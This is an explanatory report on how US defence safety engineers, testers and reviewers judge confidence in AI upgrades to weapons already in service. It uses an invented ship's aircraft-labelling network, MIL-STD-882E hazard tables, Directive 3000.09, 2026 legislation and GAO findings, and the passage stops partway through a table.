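# Judging Confidence in AI Upgrades to Weapons Already in Service

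## Weapons in service, AI upgrades and the people who must judge them

An AI upgrade to a weapon adds a function learned from data, or replaces an existing function with one. The weapon is a fielded system, meaning operational units already use it, and most of it stays the same. For example, a programme might keep a ship's radar and missiles and replace only the software that sorts neutral aircraft from hostile ones. Before the new software goes to sea, someone has to decide how far the evidence supports the claim that the weapon will behave safely. In the United States, the people who decide work under MIL-STD-882E, the Defense Department's 2012 standard practice for system safety, whose software tasks suit hand-written code.

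The US Navy research engineer Bruce Nagy (2022), in *Tips for CDRLs/Requirements when Acquiring/Developing AI-Enabled Systems*, described three obstacles to buying such an upgrade. Data scientists disagree about vocabulary, which a programme can solve by agreeing a dictionary with its contractor. Buyers often do not understand how the algorithms work, which training for buyers can solve. The third obstacle, which Nagy called the "Achilles heel", is the difficulty of knowing whether the training data represents what the algorithm will meet under the stress of real operations. Nobody had issued official guidance on how much data is enough, how good it must be, or whether simulated data can replace live recordings. Programme managers, systems engineers, testers and safety practitioners therefore lacked the education to judge confidence in weapons programmes that were already adding AI. Nagy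 considered it dangerous that working groups across the department were improvising.

Nagy's evidence came from a two-year project funded by the Naval Ordnance Safety and Security Activity (NOSSA), the Navy's weapon-safety office. The project team built a mock programme around two package-delivery robots, so the evidence supports an engineer's diagnosis rather than a survey of real weapons. Other Navy-sponsored researchers had reached the same view. Berzins (2021), in *Weapon Systems Safety When Deploying AI Technology*, wrote that the Navy needed guidance on the likelihood of unwanted events and on how to make risk decisions. Nagy and Sivapragasam (2021), in *Functional Hazard Analysis and Subsystem Hazard Analysis of Artificial Intelligence/Machine Learning Functions*, expected the lack of guidance to prevent certification altogether. Testers have since had some help from a February 2025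 guidebook on developmental testing of AI-enabled systems, listed in the Defense Acquisition University's *Policies and Guides Change Log*.

### An invented example

The numerical examples from here on use an invented ship. Its air-defence system turns radar detections into tracks, each of which follows one object. Hand-written rules label every track, and an operator approves each engagement before the ship fires a missile. The upgrade replaces the rules with a neural network, which computes its answer using a large set of numerical weights. Training sets these weights using recorded examples. The upgrade doesn't change the radar, the missiles or the need for the operator's approval.

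Safety engineers use "mishap" to mean an unintended event that causes death, injury, damage or environmental harm. The mishap feared here is that the system labels a neutral aircraft hostile and the ship shoots it down. The old rules made that labelling error 60 times on 20,000 recorded neutral tracks.

| Neutral tracks (invented) | Number | Labelled hostile by the old rules | Error rate |
|---|---|---|---|
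| Light aircraft and helicopters | 2,000 | 20 | 1.00% |
| All others | 18,000 | 40 | 0.22% |
| Total | 20,000 | 60 | 0.30% |

Light aircraft and helicopters make up a tenth of the traffic and a third of the errors. None of the 60 errors is a mishap, because an operator still has to approve the engagement. The opposite error, labelling an incoming missile neutral, can kill the ship's own crew. A network could avoid every error in the table by never labelling anything hostile.

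### Written and learned software

Traditional software safety depends on a specification, a statement of what the program should do in each situation. Kroll and Berzins (2022), in *Understanding, Assessing, and Mitigating Safety Risks in Artificial Intelligence Systems*, separate two checks that use it. Verification compares the program's behaviour with the specification, and validation checks whether the specification captures what people wanted. Both checks are possible for the ship's old rules, because a reviewer can read the rule for a slow, low-flying track and argue about it. The network has no such rule. Its specification is implicit in the recorded tracks, the labels people gave them and the objective the training process optimised, so a verifier has no text to compare a doubtful label with.

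As a result, code review and modified condition/decision coverage, two standard techniques, lose their effectiveness. The latter is a test measure that requires testers to show that each condition in a branching decision can change the outcome by itself. A neural network runs much the same arithmetic on every input and its behaviour depends on the weights, so testers can exercise every line of code and learn little about which aircraft the network will mislabel. Nagy and Sivapragasam note that for some designs engineers could in theory test every possible input, but that the computing time rules this out even for small systems. Ten inputs with 1,000 possible values each give 10^30 combinations, which would take about 30 trillion years to test at a billion tests a second.

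When the old rules mislabel a particular helicopter, a programmer can find the rule responsible, change it and retest the branches that the change affects. Kroll and Berzins point out that a learned system does not allow such "pointwise fixes". Engineers can add the helicopter to the training data and train again, but training adjusts weights used for every other track, so labels that were right may become wrong. They can also put a hand-written exception around the network, which fixes that case without changing the network. They can measure the remaining errors as a rate over many cases.

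An overall error rate can hide poor performance on one group of cases. Kroll and Berzins give the example of a system that identifies aircraft parts and sees mostly parts from aeroplanes. It could get every helicopter part wrong and still score well overall. The same could happen with the invented ship. Suppose a network made 50 errors on the 20,000 recorded tracks, ten fewer than the rules. If 40 of those errors were on light aircraft and helicopters, the error rate for that group would have doubled to 2% even though the overall rate had fallen. Testers can address this by reporting each group separately, but no algorithm can determine which groups matter, so someone who knows the air traffic has to choose them.

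Hand-written rules also produce errors, as the table shows. Kroll and Berzins warn that rule-based systems, too, contain choices about how to represent the world that their builders may have forgotten they made. The advantage of written rules is that an engineer can trace an error to its source.

### What an upgrade changes around it

An upgrade has to work with the crew, procedures and approvals set up for the function it replaces, whereas a new weapon gets these along with its software. The computers on the invented ship have the capacity that the old rules needed, and one question Nagy and Sivapragasam recorded for NOSSA is whether learned algorithms will strain processing, bandwidth and storage enough to degrade the rest of the system. The ship's operators have learned which labels to doubt. If the network mislabels different aircraft, they will doubt the wrong labels, even though the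 approval step has not changed.

US rules for re-examining a changed weapon partly account for this. Under the Department of Defense's *Joint Services Weapon Safety Review (JSWSR) Process* (2014), which applies to weapons that two or more services use, reviewers re-examine only the changed components and any others whose safety the change affects. They must also address the effect on the whole system, including changes in how people will use it, and the programme may reuse earlier tests that are pertinent. This avoids unnecessary work when the change is a replacement part. For a learned function, the rule's value depends mostly on which earlier tests count as pertinent. An old test of the missile's motor still does, but an old trial of how well operators catch wrong labels may not, because it measured how well they caught the mistakes of the old labelling rules.

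One advantage of an upgrade is that the alternative to the learned algorithm already exists. Nagy advises programmes to document why a learned algorithm suits the function better than traditional code, and to use traditional code wherever it can do the job. A team designing a new weapon has to imagine that comparison, but the invented ship's engineers can run the existing rules and the network on the same 20,000 tracks.

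A shootdown that involved no AI shows how much a target's label depends on the systems around it. On 22 December 2024, the cruiser USS *Gettysburg* was defending a carrier group in the Red Sea when it mistook a US Navy F/A-18 for a Houthi anti-ship cruise missile and shot it down. Both aviators ejected and survived. A second missile passed one or two plane lengths behind another F/A-18, according to TWZ's *How USS Gettysburg Ended Up Shooting Down A Navy F/A-18 Super Hornet*. The ship's friend-or-foe identification system had failed intermittently, and its data link with other ships and aircraft had dropped out repeatedly. The crew had reduced the ship's own radar coverage to land a helicopter, and the radar aircraft overhead also had faults. Air Force Times' *Five minutes of chaos* (2025) adds that the identification failures had gone on for weeks and that the strike group had done almost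 nothing about them.

People failed too. In its summary of the investigation, the U.S. Navy cites a lack of integrated training between the cruiser and the carrier group, weak backup among the cruiser's crew and poor cohesion across the group. The cruiser had operated with the group for only seven of the previous 45 days. A labelling function tested only with healthy inputs and a practised crew would have had neither that night.

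### Who judges, and what each of them needs

The programme manager runs the upgrade. The Department of Defense's *DoDI 5000.88* (2020) requires the lead systems engineer, who works for the manager, to build safety into the engineering and apply MIL-STD-882E to hazards, the conditions that could lead to a mishap. Safety practitioners do the analysis. The programme's safety lead normally chairs its safety working group and, for weapons that several services share, schedules the tests and reviews.

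Testing is either developmental or operational. The programme manager oversees developmental testing, which helps engineers find and fix faults. Operational testing shows whether the weapon works when its users operate it. The Chief of Naval Operations, or the Commandant in the case of the Marine Corps, is responsible for operational testing, not the acquisition chief (Department of the Navy, 2022).

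The Navy also has an independent reviewer, the Weapon System Explosives Safety Review Board, whose remit includes the software that manages and controls weapons. The board advises commands and programme managers on whether a programme has met its safety obligations. The Army and the Air Force have their own boards.

Accepting the remaining risk is a separate step, and the level of risk determines who can take it. A programme manager can accept low and medium risks. Serious risks go to the program executive officer, who oversees a group of programmes, and high risks go to the service's acquisition chief. For serious and high risks, a representative of the users must formally agree first. A medium or low rating therefore leaves the decision with the programme manager, who also has to deliver the upgrade.

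In May 2026 the U.S. Navy began replacing program executive officers with portfolio acquisition executives, who have broader scope and authority. The new office for mission systems takes in the organisation that handled shipboard combat systems. The Navy's *Department of the Navy Launches PAE Mission Systems to Accelerate Warfighting Capability* (2026) presents speed as a main purpose of the change.

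Nagy and Sivapragasam began their research by drawing up a table of stakeholders and what they want. Its main entries are summarised below. "Level of rigour" means the set of analysis and test tasks that a function's safety rating requires, and "objective quality evidence" means documented facts that a reviewer can check.

| Person or body | Needs | Fears | Situation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safety engineers, Navy and contractor | Defined level-of-rigour tasks and objective quality evidence | Guilt or liability for deaths | Know the AI function matters to safety, but have no tasks designed for it |
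| Safety review board member | The same | The same | The same |
| Programme manager | Assurance that the weapon is safe | Guilt or liability for deaths; the cost of a later retrofit | Under pressure to meet the military requirement; accepts the safety risk |
| Warfighter | Assurance that the weapon is safe | Guilt or liability for deaths | Assumes the system is safe, unaware of the missing rigour |
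| Victim of a mishap | Safety in the battle space as a non-target | Death or injury | Unaware of the hazard |
| American public | Assurance that weapons will not kill friendly forces or non-combatants | Anger and disapproval | Asks afterwards who was responsible |
| NOSSA | Processes, tools and policy for AI safety | An unsafe weapon in service | Has a long list of open questions |

The engineers and board members know that the evidence is thin but have no agreed way to strengthen it. The warfighter, who will approve the engagement and is exposed to the consequences, takes the evidence for granted. NOSSA's questions include what it means to analyse a neural network's code when even its developer only partly understands how it works, and what limits apply to confidence in the performance figures that a programme presents. The systems engineer and the tester have no rows of their own in the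 table, although Nagy named both a year later among the people who need training.

### Confidence, confidence levels and trust

For a release decision, confidence is the degree of belief in a stated claim that the evidence justifies. Evidence can bear on a specific claim such as "In the traffic this ship will meet, the network labels fewer than 3 in 1,000 neutral tracks hostile", whereas "The network is safe" is too vague to justify much confidence. By Kroll and Berzins's standard, a sceptical expert must come to believe that a property will hold under stated operating conditions. On this view, pilots and weapon operators need not follow the argument, provided that the process for accepting it deserves their trust. In the Navy table, the warfighter relies on a process that its own practitioners thought incomplete.

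A statistical confidence level is, more narrowly, the long-run success rate of the method that testers use to set a bound. If they used a 95% method to set an upper limit on the network's error rate, and repeated the whole test many times with fresh samples, about 95% of the limits would lie at or above the true rate. The figure does not mean that the network labels 95% of tracks correctly, or that the review board should be 95% sure of the upgrade. The result also depends on the sample, so a board member could accept every step of the calculation and still have little confidence in the claim because the recordings came from a different sea.

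Trust is an operator's readiness to rely on the system, and it can be much higher or lower than the evidence supports. The *Gettysburg* investigators put most of the blame on the commanding officer's decision to fire, but Breaking Defense (2025) reports that they also cited over-reliance on the accuracy of information from the ship's technology. The watchstanders did not know that the identification system was not working. Operators can also trust too little, and ignore or switch off a system that works. Asking operators how much they trust a system may not show how much they rely on it. Kroll and Berzins cite studies in which people rated advice from machines below advice from humans, whatever its real quality, yet followed the machines' advice more often.

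Nagy uses "trust" to mean something closer to justified confidence, and sets its limits by sorting what a model may encounter in battle into facts, assumptions, absent data and surprises. Developers can check that training data matches known facts, test how far inputs may vary from that data, and prepare the model for sensors that fail or return nothing. But they cannot prepare it for an input that nobody anticipated, and Nagy concludes that nobody can predict how the model will respond to one. In the invented example, a type of aircraft absent from the 20,000 recordings would be such an input, and no error rate calculated from those recordings would cover it.

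## What official guidance says and what it leaves out

As of December 2026, US programmes that add AI to a weapon have more official guidance documents than in 2022, when Nagy complained that these were lacking. Most of the documents establish who must approve the weapon or list subjects that its engineers must cover. They give far less detail about the amount of evidence needed to justify confidence in a function learned from data.

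The documents also differ in how binding they are. Acts of Congress and Defense Department directives bind the department's officials. A military standard binds a contractor if the contract cites it. Guidebooks and advisories are not binding, although programme managers who ignore one may have to explain why to a review board.

### The safety standard and its revision

The department amended MIL-STD-882E on 27 September 2023, according to AcqNotes, a reference website on defence acquisition. The standard covers hardware and software from design to disposal. It requires programmes to eliminate hazards, including those from AI and autonomy, where possible and to minimise the risk from the rest. If a contract cites the standard but names none of its tasks, only the definitions and general requirements are mandatory. A buyer who wants a functional hazard analysis, which is a table of what happens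 if each function fails or malfunctions, has to name that task in the contract.

The standard has no method designed for AI. Green said this in a 2023 presentation for NDIA, a US defence industry association, and added that a revision was under way. For ordinary software, the standard bases the amount of analysis and testing on both how much control the software has over a hazard and how severe the possible mishap is. Engineers could rate the invented ship's network in the same way and learn that it needs thorough examination. But they would then be directed to tasks such as code review, which reveal little about a network.

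The next edition is to be MIL-STD-882F. In another 2023 presentation for NDIA, Hales described the procedure for writing it. Subgroups list gaps in the current text, and the chairs of their working group merge duplicates and send proposed changes to a joint-service body. The working group addresses that body's responses and then writes a first draft. In 2024, also for NDIA, DeLuca listed the joint body's tasks, including considering whether a standard written outside government could meet the Pentagon's needs. MIL-STD-882F does not appear to have been published by December 2026, so a programme should write its contract against 882E and treat any AI provisions attributed to 882F as a draft.

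The services' software safety authorities also publish a joint implementation guide, which expands the standard's software tasks into detailed steps. These steps suit hand-written code. For example, one step is to trace each safety requirement to the part of the program that fulfils it. On the invented ship, engineers would have to trace the requirement not to label neutral aircraft hostile to every weight in the network, so they would learn nothing from tracing it.

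### Advice on unmanned systems, aircraft and missiles

The Pentagon has updated its guide to safety precepts, or guiding principles, for unmanned systems. The release notice, *DoD Releases Updated Unmanned System Safety Engineering Precepts Guide for DoD Acquisition*, lists programmatic, design and operational precepts. The guide, intended for government programme managers, also analyses the main safety concerns with unmanned systems and assesses the state of the art in AI. It does not cover a crewed ship with a new labelling network. The ship's engineers could use the precepts as a checklist, but they would still have to decide what test result shows that the network satisfies each one.

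For aircraft, the nearest document is the U.S. Air Force's *Using AI/Complex Functions to Support Safety Critical Functionality* (2022), or airworthiness advisory AA-22-02. It alerts programme offices to how the Air Force expects them to tailor an aircraft's certification basis, the set of airworthiness criteria it has to meet, when AI supports a safety-critical function. The advisory concentrates on the computer systems and software section of MIL-HDBK-516C, the military handbook of airworthiness criteria. Its purpose is awareness, so each programme office still has to settle the tailored criteria, and the evidence for meeting them, for its own aircraft.

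The Army's Aviation and Missile Command has approached the problem through materiel release, the Army's process for approving equipment for use by soldiers, training, or demonstrations and tests. Mutuel (2024), in *Adapted Risk Assessment for Safety Certification of AI-Enabled Mission Software Applications*, presented the command's plans to adapt risk assessment to AI. The briefing starts from the need to field new capabilities quickly with limited resources, and it covers the capture and curation of supporting data as a separate topic alongside certification. It describes an initiative and is not binding.

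Local rules can be more binding than national advice. On 1 May 2026, the Arnold Engineering and Development Complex, an Air Force test centre, issued a mandatory supplement to the U.S. Air Force's *The Department of the Air Force Mishap Prevention Program* (2026). The supplement adds guidance on system and software safety. A programme that plans to test at such a centre needs to check the centre's rules as well as the department's.

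### The directive on autonomy in weapons

Directive 3000.09 governs how the US Department of Defense develops and fields autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons. Scharre (2023), who led the working group that drafted the original, writes in *DoD Autonomous Weapons Policy* that the version of 25 January 2023 was the first major update since 2012. Garamone (2023) reported for the department, in *DOD Updates Autonomy in Weapons System Directive*, that the core requirement did not change. Designers must still let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force".

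This wording does not require a person to control the weapon by hand. *The NDAA* (Basumallik, Jumper and Arnold, 2026), a commentary on the annual defence policy act, cites a Congressional Research Service analyst who explains that a person may assess an area and decide to deploy a weapon that then operates by itself. Autonomous weapons normally need senior approval twice, before formal development and again before fielding. The under secretary for policy and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff give approval at both stages. The under secretary for research and engineering joins them for the first, and the under secretary for acquisition and sustainment for the second. The deputy secretary can waive these reviews for "urgent military need".

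The invented ship's operator still approves every engagement, so the rule on human judgement applies to the upgrade but the senior reviews normally would not. This leaves a gap for programmes of this kind, because the network's labels will shape what the operator approves, while the directive's heaviest scrutiny is for weapons that select and engage targets without that approval. There may also be few precedents to consult. Human Rights Watch (2023) quotes a department spokesperson who reportedly said in 2019 that no weapon had yet needed the senior review. Tan (2026), in *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul*, raises the more basic problem that people do not agree on what "autonomous weapons" means.

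A new version may replace the 2023 text. The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), which President Trump signed on 5 June, gave the Secretary of Defense 90 days, until 3 September 2026, to update the directive and required the secretary to review it every year afterwards. A programme should confirm which text is in force before it relies on the approval steps above. Congress requires a briefing within 30 days of any change to the directive.

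### Manuals for testers, and the office that oversees them

Two documents deal directly with testing AI. A Defense Department manual of December 2024, DoDM 5000.101, covers operational and live-fire testing of AI-enabled and autonomous systems. The February 2025 guidebook covers developmental testing and is advisory. They help testers decide what to plan for, but no general document could set one sample size or one acceptable error rate for every weapon. The invented ship's testers would have to derive both from the mishap they fear, the traffic they expect and the risk the approving official will accept.

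On 27 May 2025 the Secretary of Defense ordered the office of the Director, Operational Test and Evaluation, the Pentagon's independent authority on operational testing, to cut staff and drop any functions that were redundant or not required by law. The office lost nearly 100 civilian posts, according to Breaking Defense's *Recent DoD changes risk fielding weapons with hidden problems, watchdog warns* (2026). The order prompted a review by the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress. GAO found that the remaining staff had taken on more programmes, or programmes in fields of warfare they did not know well. It warned that troops could receive weapons with "undocumented shortfalls".

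Weapons on the Pentagon's faster buying routes get the least of this oversight. Defense News' *Pentagon's push to field weapons faster risks outrunning its own oversight* (2026) reports that about 110 programmes were using the "middle tier" route, which skips some traditional acquisition steps, in February 2026. The independent office had 15 of them on its oversight list, although it had received $10.6 million in fiscal 2024 specifically to oversee more. An AI upgrade bought this way could therefore reach a ship without the office examining the tests.

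### New laws and orders

The defence policy act for fiscal year 2026 requires the Pentagon to produce a standard framework for assessing the AI models it uses. The framework must cover performance standards, development documentation and testing procedures. The depth of assessment must depend on the risk of the final use. Congress set no performance thresholds. The framework is due in June 2027, and the Pentagon has until January 2028 to assess its major AI systems.

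The act may not cover the upgrades that need it most. It defines a major system as one with at least 500 users in the department each year, and it excludes systems still in research or testing. If only a handful of operators on each of a few ships used the invented network, it could fall below the threshold, even though its errors could kill people. Basumallik and colleagues similarly argue that the exclusions may cover some of the highest-stakes systems, and suggest that Congress ask how the department will assess those systems.

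Another section of the act calls for a security framework against threats such as insider attacks, tampering and data poisoning, in which an attacker plants corrupted examples in the training data. The department must then apply the framework's practices to its AI contractors while weighing the drawbacks of slower development. A third section requires the department to notify Congress within 30 days of waiving Directive 3000.09. The notice must describe the weapon, give the reason for the waiver and state how long it is expected to last. Basumallik and colleagues note that the section does not require an update if a waiver lasts longer than expected.

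According to a summary by the technology supplier Carahsoft, the June 2026 memorandum also requires AI to be reliable, robust, steerable and controllable, with rigorous testing and evaluation throughout. Commanders remain responsible at every level. No vendor may disable or modify a fielded system without the government's knowledge and approval, so the invented ship's supplier could not send it a retrained network as a routine software update. The summary gives no numerical standard for "rigorous" testing.

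Congress was working on further rules in July 2026. The House draft of the next defence act would require procedures to identify the people who authorise, supervise and terminate a use of force. The Senate draft went into much more detail on autonomous weapons but did not address the waiver process. The drafts also covered the reporting of AI incidents within the department. Basumallik and colleagues caution that the final text could differ substantially.

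### British, NATO and civil aviation documents

Britain's Ministry of Defence has a single policy for AI, JSP 936, *Dependable Artificial Intelligence in Defence*, which it published in November 2024. It binds the ministry's teams, covers AI from planning to disposal, and makes named senior officers answerable for responsible AI in their parts of the ministry. US duties are spread across safety standards, test manuals and ethics memoranda, so a US programme could use JSP 936 to check that someone is responsible for each duty. Like the US guidance, JSP 936 leaves each team to judge how much evidence its system needs.

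NATO adopted six principles for responsible AI in 2021, including reliability and traceability. The principles state aims but give engineers no procedure. AOP-52, NATO's guidance on software safety for munitions, does contain procedures, but they were written for conventional code.

Civil aviation has a more usable method. The European Union Aviation Safety Agency's 2024 concept paper on machine learning sets objectives for "learning assurance". Applicants define the conditions in which the model will operate, show that their data is complete and representative for those conditions, and address how well the model performs on data it has not seen. These objectives are closely related to Nagy's worry about training data. But a civil regulator can expect air traffic to behave much as it did last year, while an enemy has reasons to behave differently. The invented ship's engineers could therefore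 borrow the structure without assuming that the same data would be enough.

### What GAO found in October 2026

GAO's *Artificial Intelligence*, published on 14 October 2026, reviews how the Pentagon applies its guidance on "Responsible AI", the department's name for its approach to making AI safe and trustworthy. It traces the guidance from ethical principles in 2020 to six tenets in a 2021 memorandum and a 2022 plan with 64 lines of effort. The Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office provides guidance and policies, and the services and agencies carry out most of them. Alissa Czyz, who directed the review, told NPR (*The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows*, 2026) that the tenets came in a memo and lacked the status of a department instruction.

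GAO surveyed ten parts of the department and asked each about one AI project. Bot Mutiny's *Pentagon Responsible AI* (2026) lists them as the Army, Navy, Air Force, Space Force, Marine Corps, two intelligence agencies, the Defense Threat Reduction Agency, Special Operations Command and Cyber Command. The survey ran from 12 June to 14 August 2025, and GAO kept the project summaries current to March 2026. The projects, not all of them weapons, included automatic target recognition and agentic AI, which is software that carries out tasks with some independence. The main counts come from EconoTimes' *GAO Finds Uneven Oversight Across 10 Pentagon AI Use Cases* (2026).

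| Answer or finding | Out of ten |
|---|---|
| Had set up, or begun to set up, an oversight body in guidance | 9 |
| Had taken steps to set up oversight activities in guidance | 7 |
| Had identified risks in operational use | 6 |
| Had no project requirements aligned with the tenets | 4 |
| Expected continuous monitoring of outputs after deployment | 7 |
| Did not know whether continuous monitoring would happen | 3 |

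GAO warned that ten projects cannot represent the department, which had reported 378 AI uses by February 2026. The answers also came from the projects' own officials, and some projects were at an early stage. Within those limits, the six teams that had identified risks are mildly encouraging, because safety work starts with finding hazards. The four with no matching requirements are more worrying. A contractor builds and tests to requirements, so a tenet that never becomes a requirement is unlikely to produce evidence for a release decision.

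Some difficulties were practical. A Marine Corps respondent noted that Responsible AI tools were not available on classified networks, where much weapons work is done. An Air Force respondent complained that companies' proprietary models gave too little insight into their data and algorithms.

Few central staff might be able to help. The Responsible AI Division had filled three of its ten authorised posts by February 2026, and officials thought it was unlikely to fill the rest during a reorganisation. In April, 29 of the 64 lines of effort were unfinished. The working council that coordinates the subject did not meet from late 2024 until August 2025, and officials from four organisations told GAO that collaboration would have eased problems they had during that period.

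GAO recommended that the department give the council a charter and address the division's staffing needs. The Pentagon agreed to both by email. A GAO representative told NPR that the Pentagon had acted on neither by 22 October, and the Pentagon did not answer NPR's question about when it would. In April, GAO's *Artificial Intelligence Acquisitions* (2026) had also urged federal agencies to collect and apply lessons from buying AI.

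### The dispute over speed

In a January 2026 speech, Secretary of Defense Pete Hegseth objected to committee cycles that last months or years, and argued that moving too slowly endangers the country more than "imperfect alignment" does, meaning AI that does not behave quite as its makers intended. Defence against drones is the clearest case for this view, because attackers can change their drones faster than a traditional programme can field a response. Vincent (2026) reported in October, in *Hegseth issues new directive to hasten U.S. military's counter-drone pursuits*, that a spokesperson for the counter-drone task force refused to accept "a slow-moving bureaucracy". In November, Hegseth issued a corrected version of his counter-drone guidance, which aimed to reform the lengthy approvals for counter-drone weapons, according to Vincent (2026) in *Hegseth issues 'corrected copy' of recently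 unveiled counter-drone guidance*.

The argument is especially strong for upgrades because the old system stays in use while reviewers deliberate. If the invented network made fewer errors of both kinds than the old rules, each month of delay would expose the crew and neutral aircraft to avoidable risk. But the conclusion depends on the network being better, which the reviewers still have to determine.

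Critics think safeguards are weakening. Small Wars Journal's *Speed Over Caution* (2026) reads the June memorandum as a shift from cautious governance to rapid adoption. *White House Publishes National Security Presidential Memorandum, Removing Guardrails on AI* (2026), from the privacy advocacy group EPIC, says the memorandum pays "lip service" to rights and privacy law. Two experts writing for CFR, a foreign-policy think tank, found strengths in the memorandum but also gaps that Congress should address. Human Rights Watch called the waiver in Directive 3000.09 a significant loophole well before the current push for speed. The 2026 act leaves the waiver in place but makes it harder to use without being noticed.

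The two sides disagree mainly about what causes delay. If most of it comes from duplicated paperwork, cutting review saves time with little loss of safety. GAO's findings suggest that at least some delay comes from too little coordination and too few staff. Air Force officials had trouble getting working practices from other organisations while the council was not meeting, and a test officer with too many programmes is unlikely to work faster than one with a few. The department's 2022 plan presented Responsible AI as a way to speed adoption, on the reasoning that people use systems they trust. The critics' evidence is also limited. GAO warned that a smaller staff at the test office may miss problems, but that warning does not show that a particular AI weapon failed after a hurried review.

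### Where to look first

| Practitioner's question | Nearest usable document | What the programme must still decide |
|---|---|---|
| Which hazards does the AI function affect? | MIL-STD-882E | How to analyse a function with no written rules |
| Which software safety tasks apply? | Joint software safety implementation guide | What replaces tasks that depend on readable code |
| Which principles apply to an unmanned system? | Unmanned systems precepts guide | Which tests would show that the design respects them |
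| Which airworthiness criteria need tailoring? | Air Force advisory AA-22-02 | The evidence for each tailored criterion |
| Does the weapon need senior review for autonomy? | Directive 3000.09, after a check for a 2026 revision | How far the AI shapes the operator's choice |
| How should testers plan? | 2025 guidebook for developmental testing; 2024 manual for operational testing | Sample size and acceptable error rate |
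| Does the training data represent real use? | European civil aviation concept paper on machine learning | How to allow for an enemy who adapts |
| Who answers for the AI during its life? | JSP 936, as a model outside Britain | Names for each duty under US rules |
| Who can accept the remaining risk? | The Pentagon's 5000-series instructions | Whether the evidence supports the risk rating |
| How much evidence is enough? | No document with a general answer | A threshold for each claim, agreed with reviewers before testing |

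## Finding the AI functions and rating their hazards

In a functional hazard analysis, one of the earliest safety analyses of an upgrade, engineers rate each function by its worst outcome and by how much control the software has over it. Together the two ratings give the software criticality index, a number from 1 to 5 that determines which analyses and tests the function needs. The method works for AI until this last step, where the most demanding tasks depend on engineers being able to read a program's logic in its code.

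The definitions and tables below come from MIL-STD-882E, the Department of Defense's *System Safety* (2012). The September 2023 amendment added wording on civilian harm and made minor edits. In *Department of Defense Joint System Safety Standards Working Group Status*, Hales (2023) lists no change to the software tables, so the 2012 versions still apply.

### Listing what the upgrade changes

If a contract includes the functional hazard analysis task, the contractor must update the analysis when the system's design or use changes. The analysis covers each component and the interfaces between components, including what passes across them. The Joint Services Software Safety Authorities' *Software System Safety Implementation Process and Tasks Supporting MIL-STD-882E* (2018) advises engineers to list what they think the system can do and reconcile that list with the functions in the specification.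 Bought-in components often have undocumented functions. Engineers should also list what the system must never do.

An upgrade team can compare the new system with the old one. On the invented ship, the obvious change is that a network replaces the labelling rules. Suppose the engineers find three more. The old rules used only a track's speed, height and course, but the contractor wants the network to use the aircraft's friend-or-foe reply as well. The network must observe a track for longer than the rules did, so its labels may appear later. The new console displays a score with each label instead of the rule behind it, so the operator loses a way to spot a bad label. A list limited to software changes would omit the effects on timing and on the crew, which both affect the rating later.

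### Working out what each failure could cause

The joint guide has engineers consider four ways each function can fail. The function can be unavailable, malfunction, happen out of sequence or happen at the wrong time. For the invented ship, the first part of the analysis might look like this.

| Failure | Example on the invented ship | Worst outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Unavailable | No label appears | The crew identifies a missile too late to stop it |
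| Malfunction | A neutral aircraft gets a hostile label | The ship shoots down the aircraft |
| Malfunction | An incoming missile gets a neutral label | The missile hits the ship |
| Out of sequence | A new track inherits the label of an old one | The ship shoots down the wrong aircraft |
| Wrong time | The label appears too late for a proper check | The operator approves a wrong engagement |

A network can produce the hostile label in the second row even when all its parts work as its developers intended. The row belongs in the table because the guide's definition of a malfunction includes unexpected results. An analyst who looked only for crashes and broken parts might leave it out.

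Each outcome then gets a severity category.

| Severity | Harm that could result (any one is enough) |
|---|---|
| 1, Catastrophic | Death; permanent total disability; irreversible significant environmental damage; loss of $10 million or more |
| 2, Critical | Permanent partial disability; injury or illness that may put at least three people in hospital; reversible significant environmental damage; loss of $1 million to under $10 million |
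| 3, Marginal | Injury or illness that costs at least one working day; reversible moderate environmental damage; loss of $100,000 to under $1 million |
| 4, Negligible | Injury or illness that costs no working days; minimal environmental damage; loss under $100,000 |

Every outcome on the invented ship is rated catastrophic because people could die. When a function has several possible outcomes, the guide gives it the severity of the worst one. The top category is broad, so shooting down a two-seat aircraft gets the same rating as shooting down an airliner. Severity also does not depend on how often the failure happens.

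A function is safety-significant if its failure could cause or contribute to a mishap in any of the four categories. If the mishap would be catastrophic or critical, the function is also safety-critical.

### Rating the software's control

Engineers rate most hazards by combining severity with the probability of a mishap. For software, the standard replaces probability with five software control categories, which rate how much control the software has. It does this because engineers can rarely work out how likely a single software function is to fail and cannot base the figure on historical data. In the table below, "hardware" means equipment that could contribute to a mishap.

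| Control category | What the software does |
|---|---|
| 1, Autonomous | Controls hardware when nobody and nothing else can detect a problem and safely intervene |
| 2, Semi-autonomous | Controls hardware, but independent safety mechanisms have time to intervene; or displays information that an operator must act on immediately to prevent or control a mishap |
| 3, Redundant fault tolerant | Issues commands that a person or another system must complete, or supplies safety-critical information for critical decisions; in both cases, redundant and independent safeguards cover each hazardous condition |
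| 4, Influential | Supplies safety-related information for an operator's decisions, but avoiding a mishap does not require the operator to act |
| 5, No safety impact | Neither controls hardware nor supplies safety-significant information |

The joint guide describes a check that helps with this judgement. Engineers draw a fault tree, a diagram of the events that would have to combine to cause the mishap, and set the probability of software failure to one. On the invented ship, they would assume that the software labels every neutral aircraft hostile and ask what still prevents a shootdown. The remaining safeguards are the operator and whatever the operator can use to find out that the label is wrong.

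The operator's approval gives no such protection when a missile is labelled neutral, because there is then no proposed engagement to approve. For the rest of the example, suppose the ship has a hand-written alarm that sounds for any fast track closing on it, whatever the label, and that the upgrade does not change this alarm. Without an independent check like this, the team would have to put the labelling function in category 2 for the missed missile, even if the operator could freely refuse engagements.

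### Reading off the index and the tasks

Severity and control category together give the criticality index.

| Control category | Catastrophic | Critical | Marginal | Negligible |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 3 | 4 |
| 2 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
| 3 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 4 |
| 4 | 3 | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 |

Nagy and Sivapragasam treat category 3, and so index 2, as the best rating available to software that supplies safety-critical information about a catastrophic hazard. They rule out category 4, which would give index 3 in the catastrophic column, because it covers "safety-related" information, and the standard uses that term only for marginal and negligible outcomes.

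The index sets the minimum rigour needed to assess the software's contribution to risk, but does not measure the risk itself. The standard also specifies what to record if a programme never defines the required tasks or fails to finish them.

| Index | Required tasks | Risk to record if tasks are missing |
|---|---|---|
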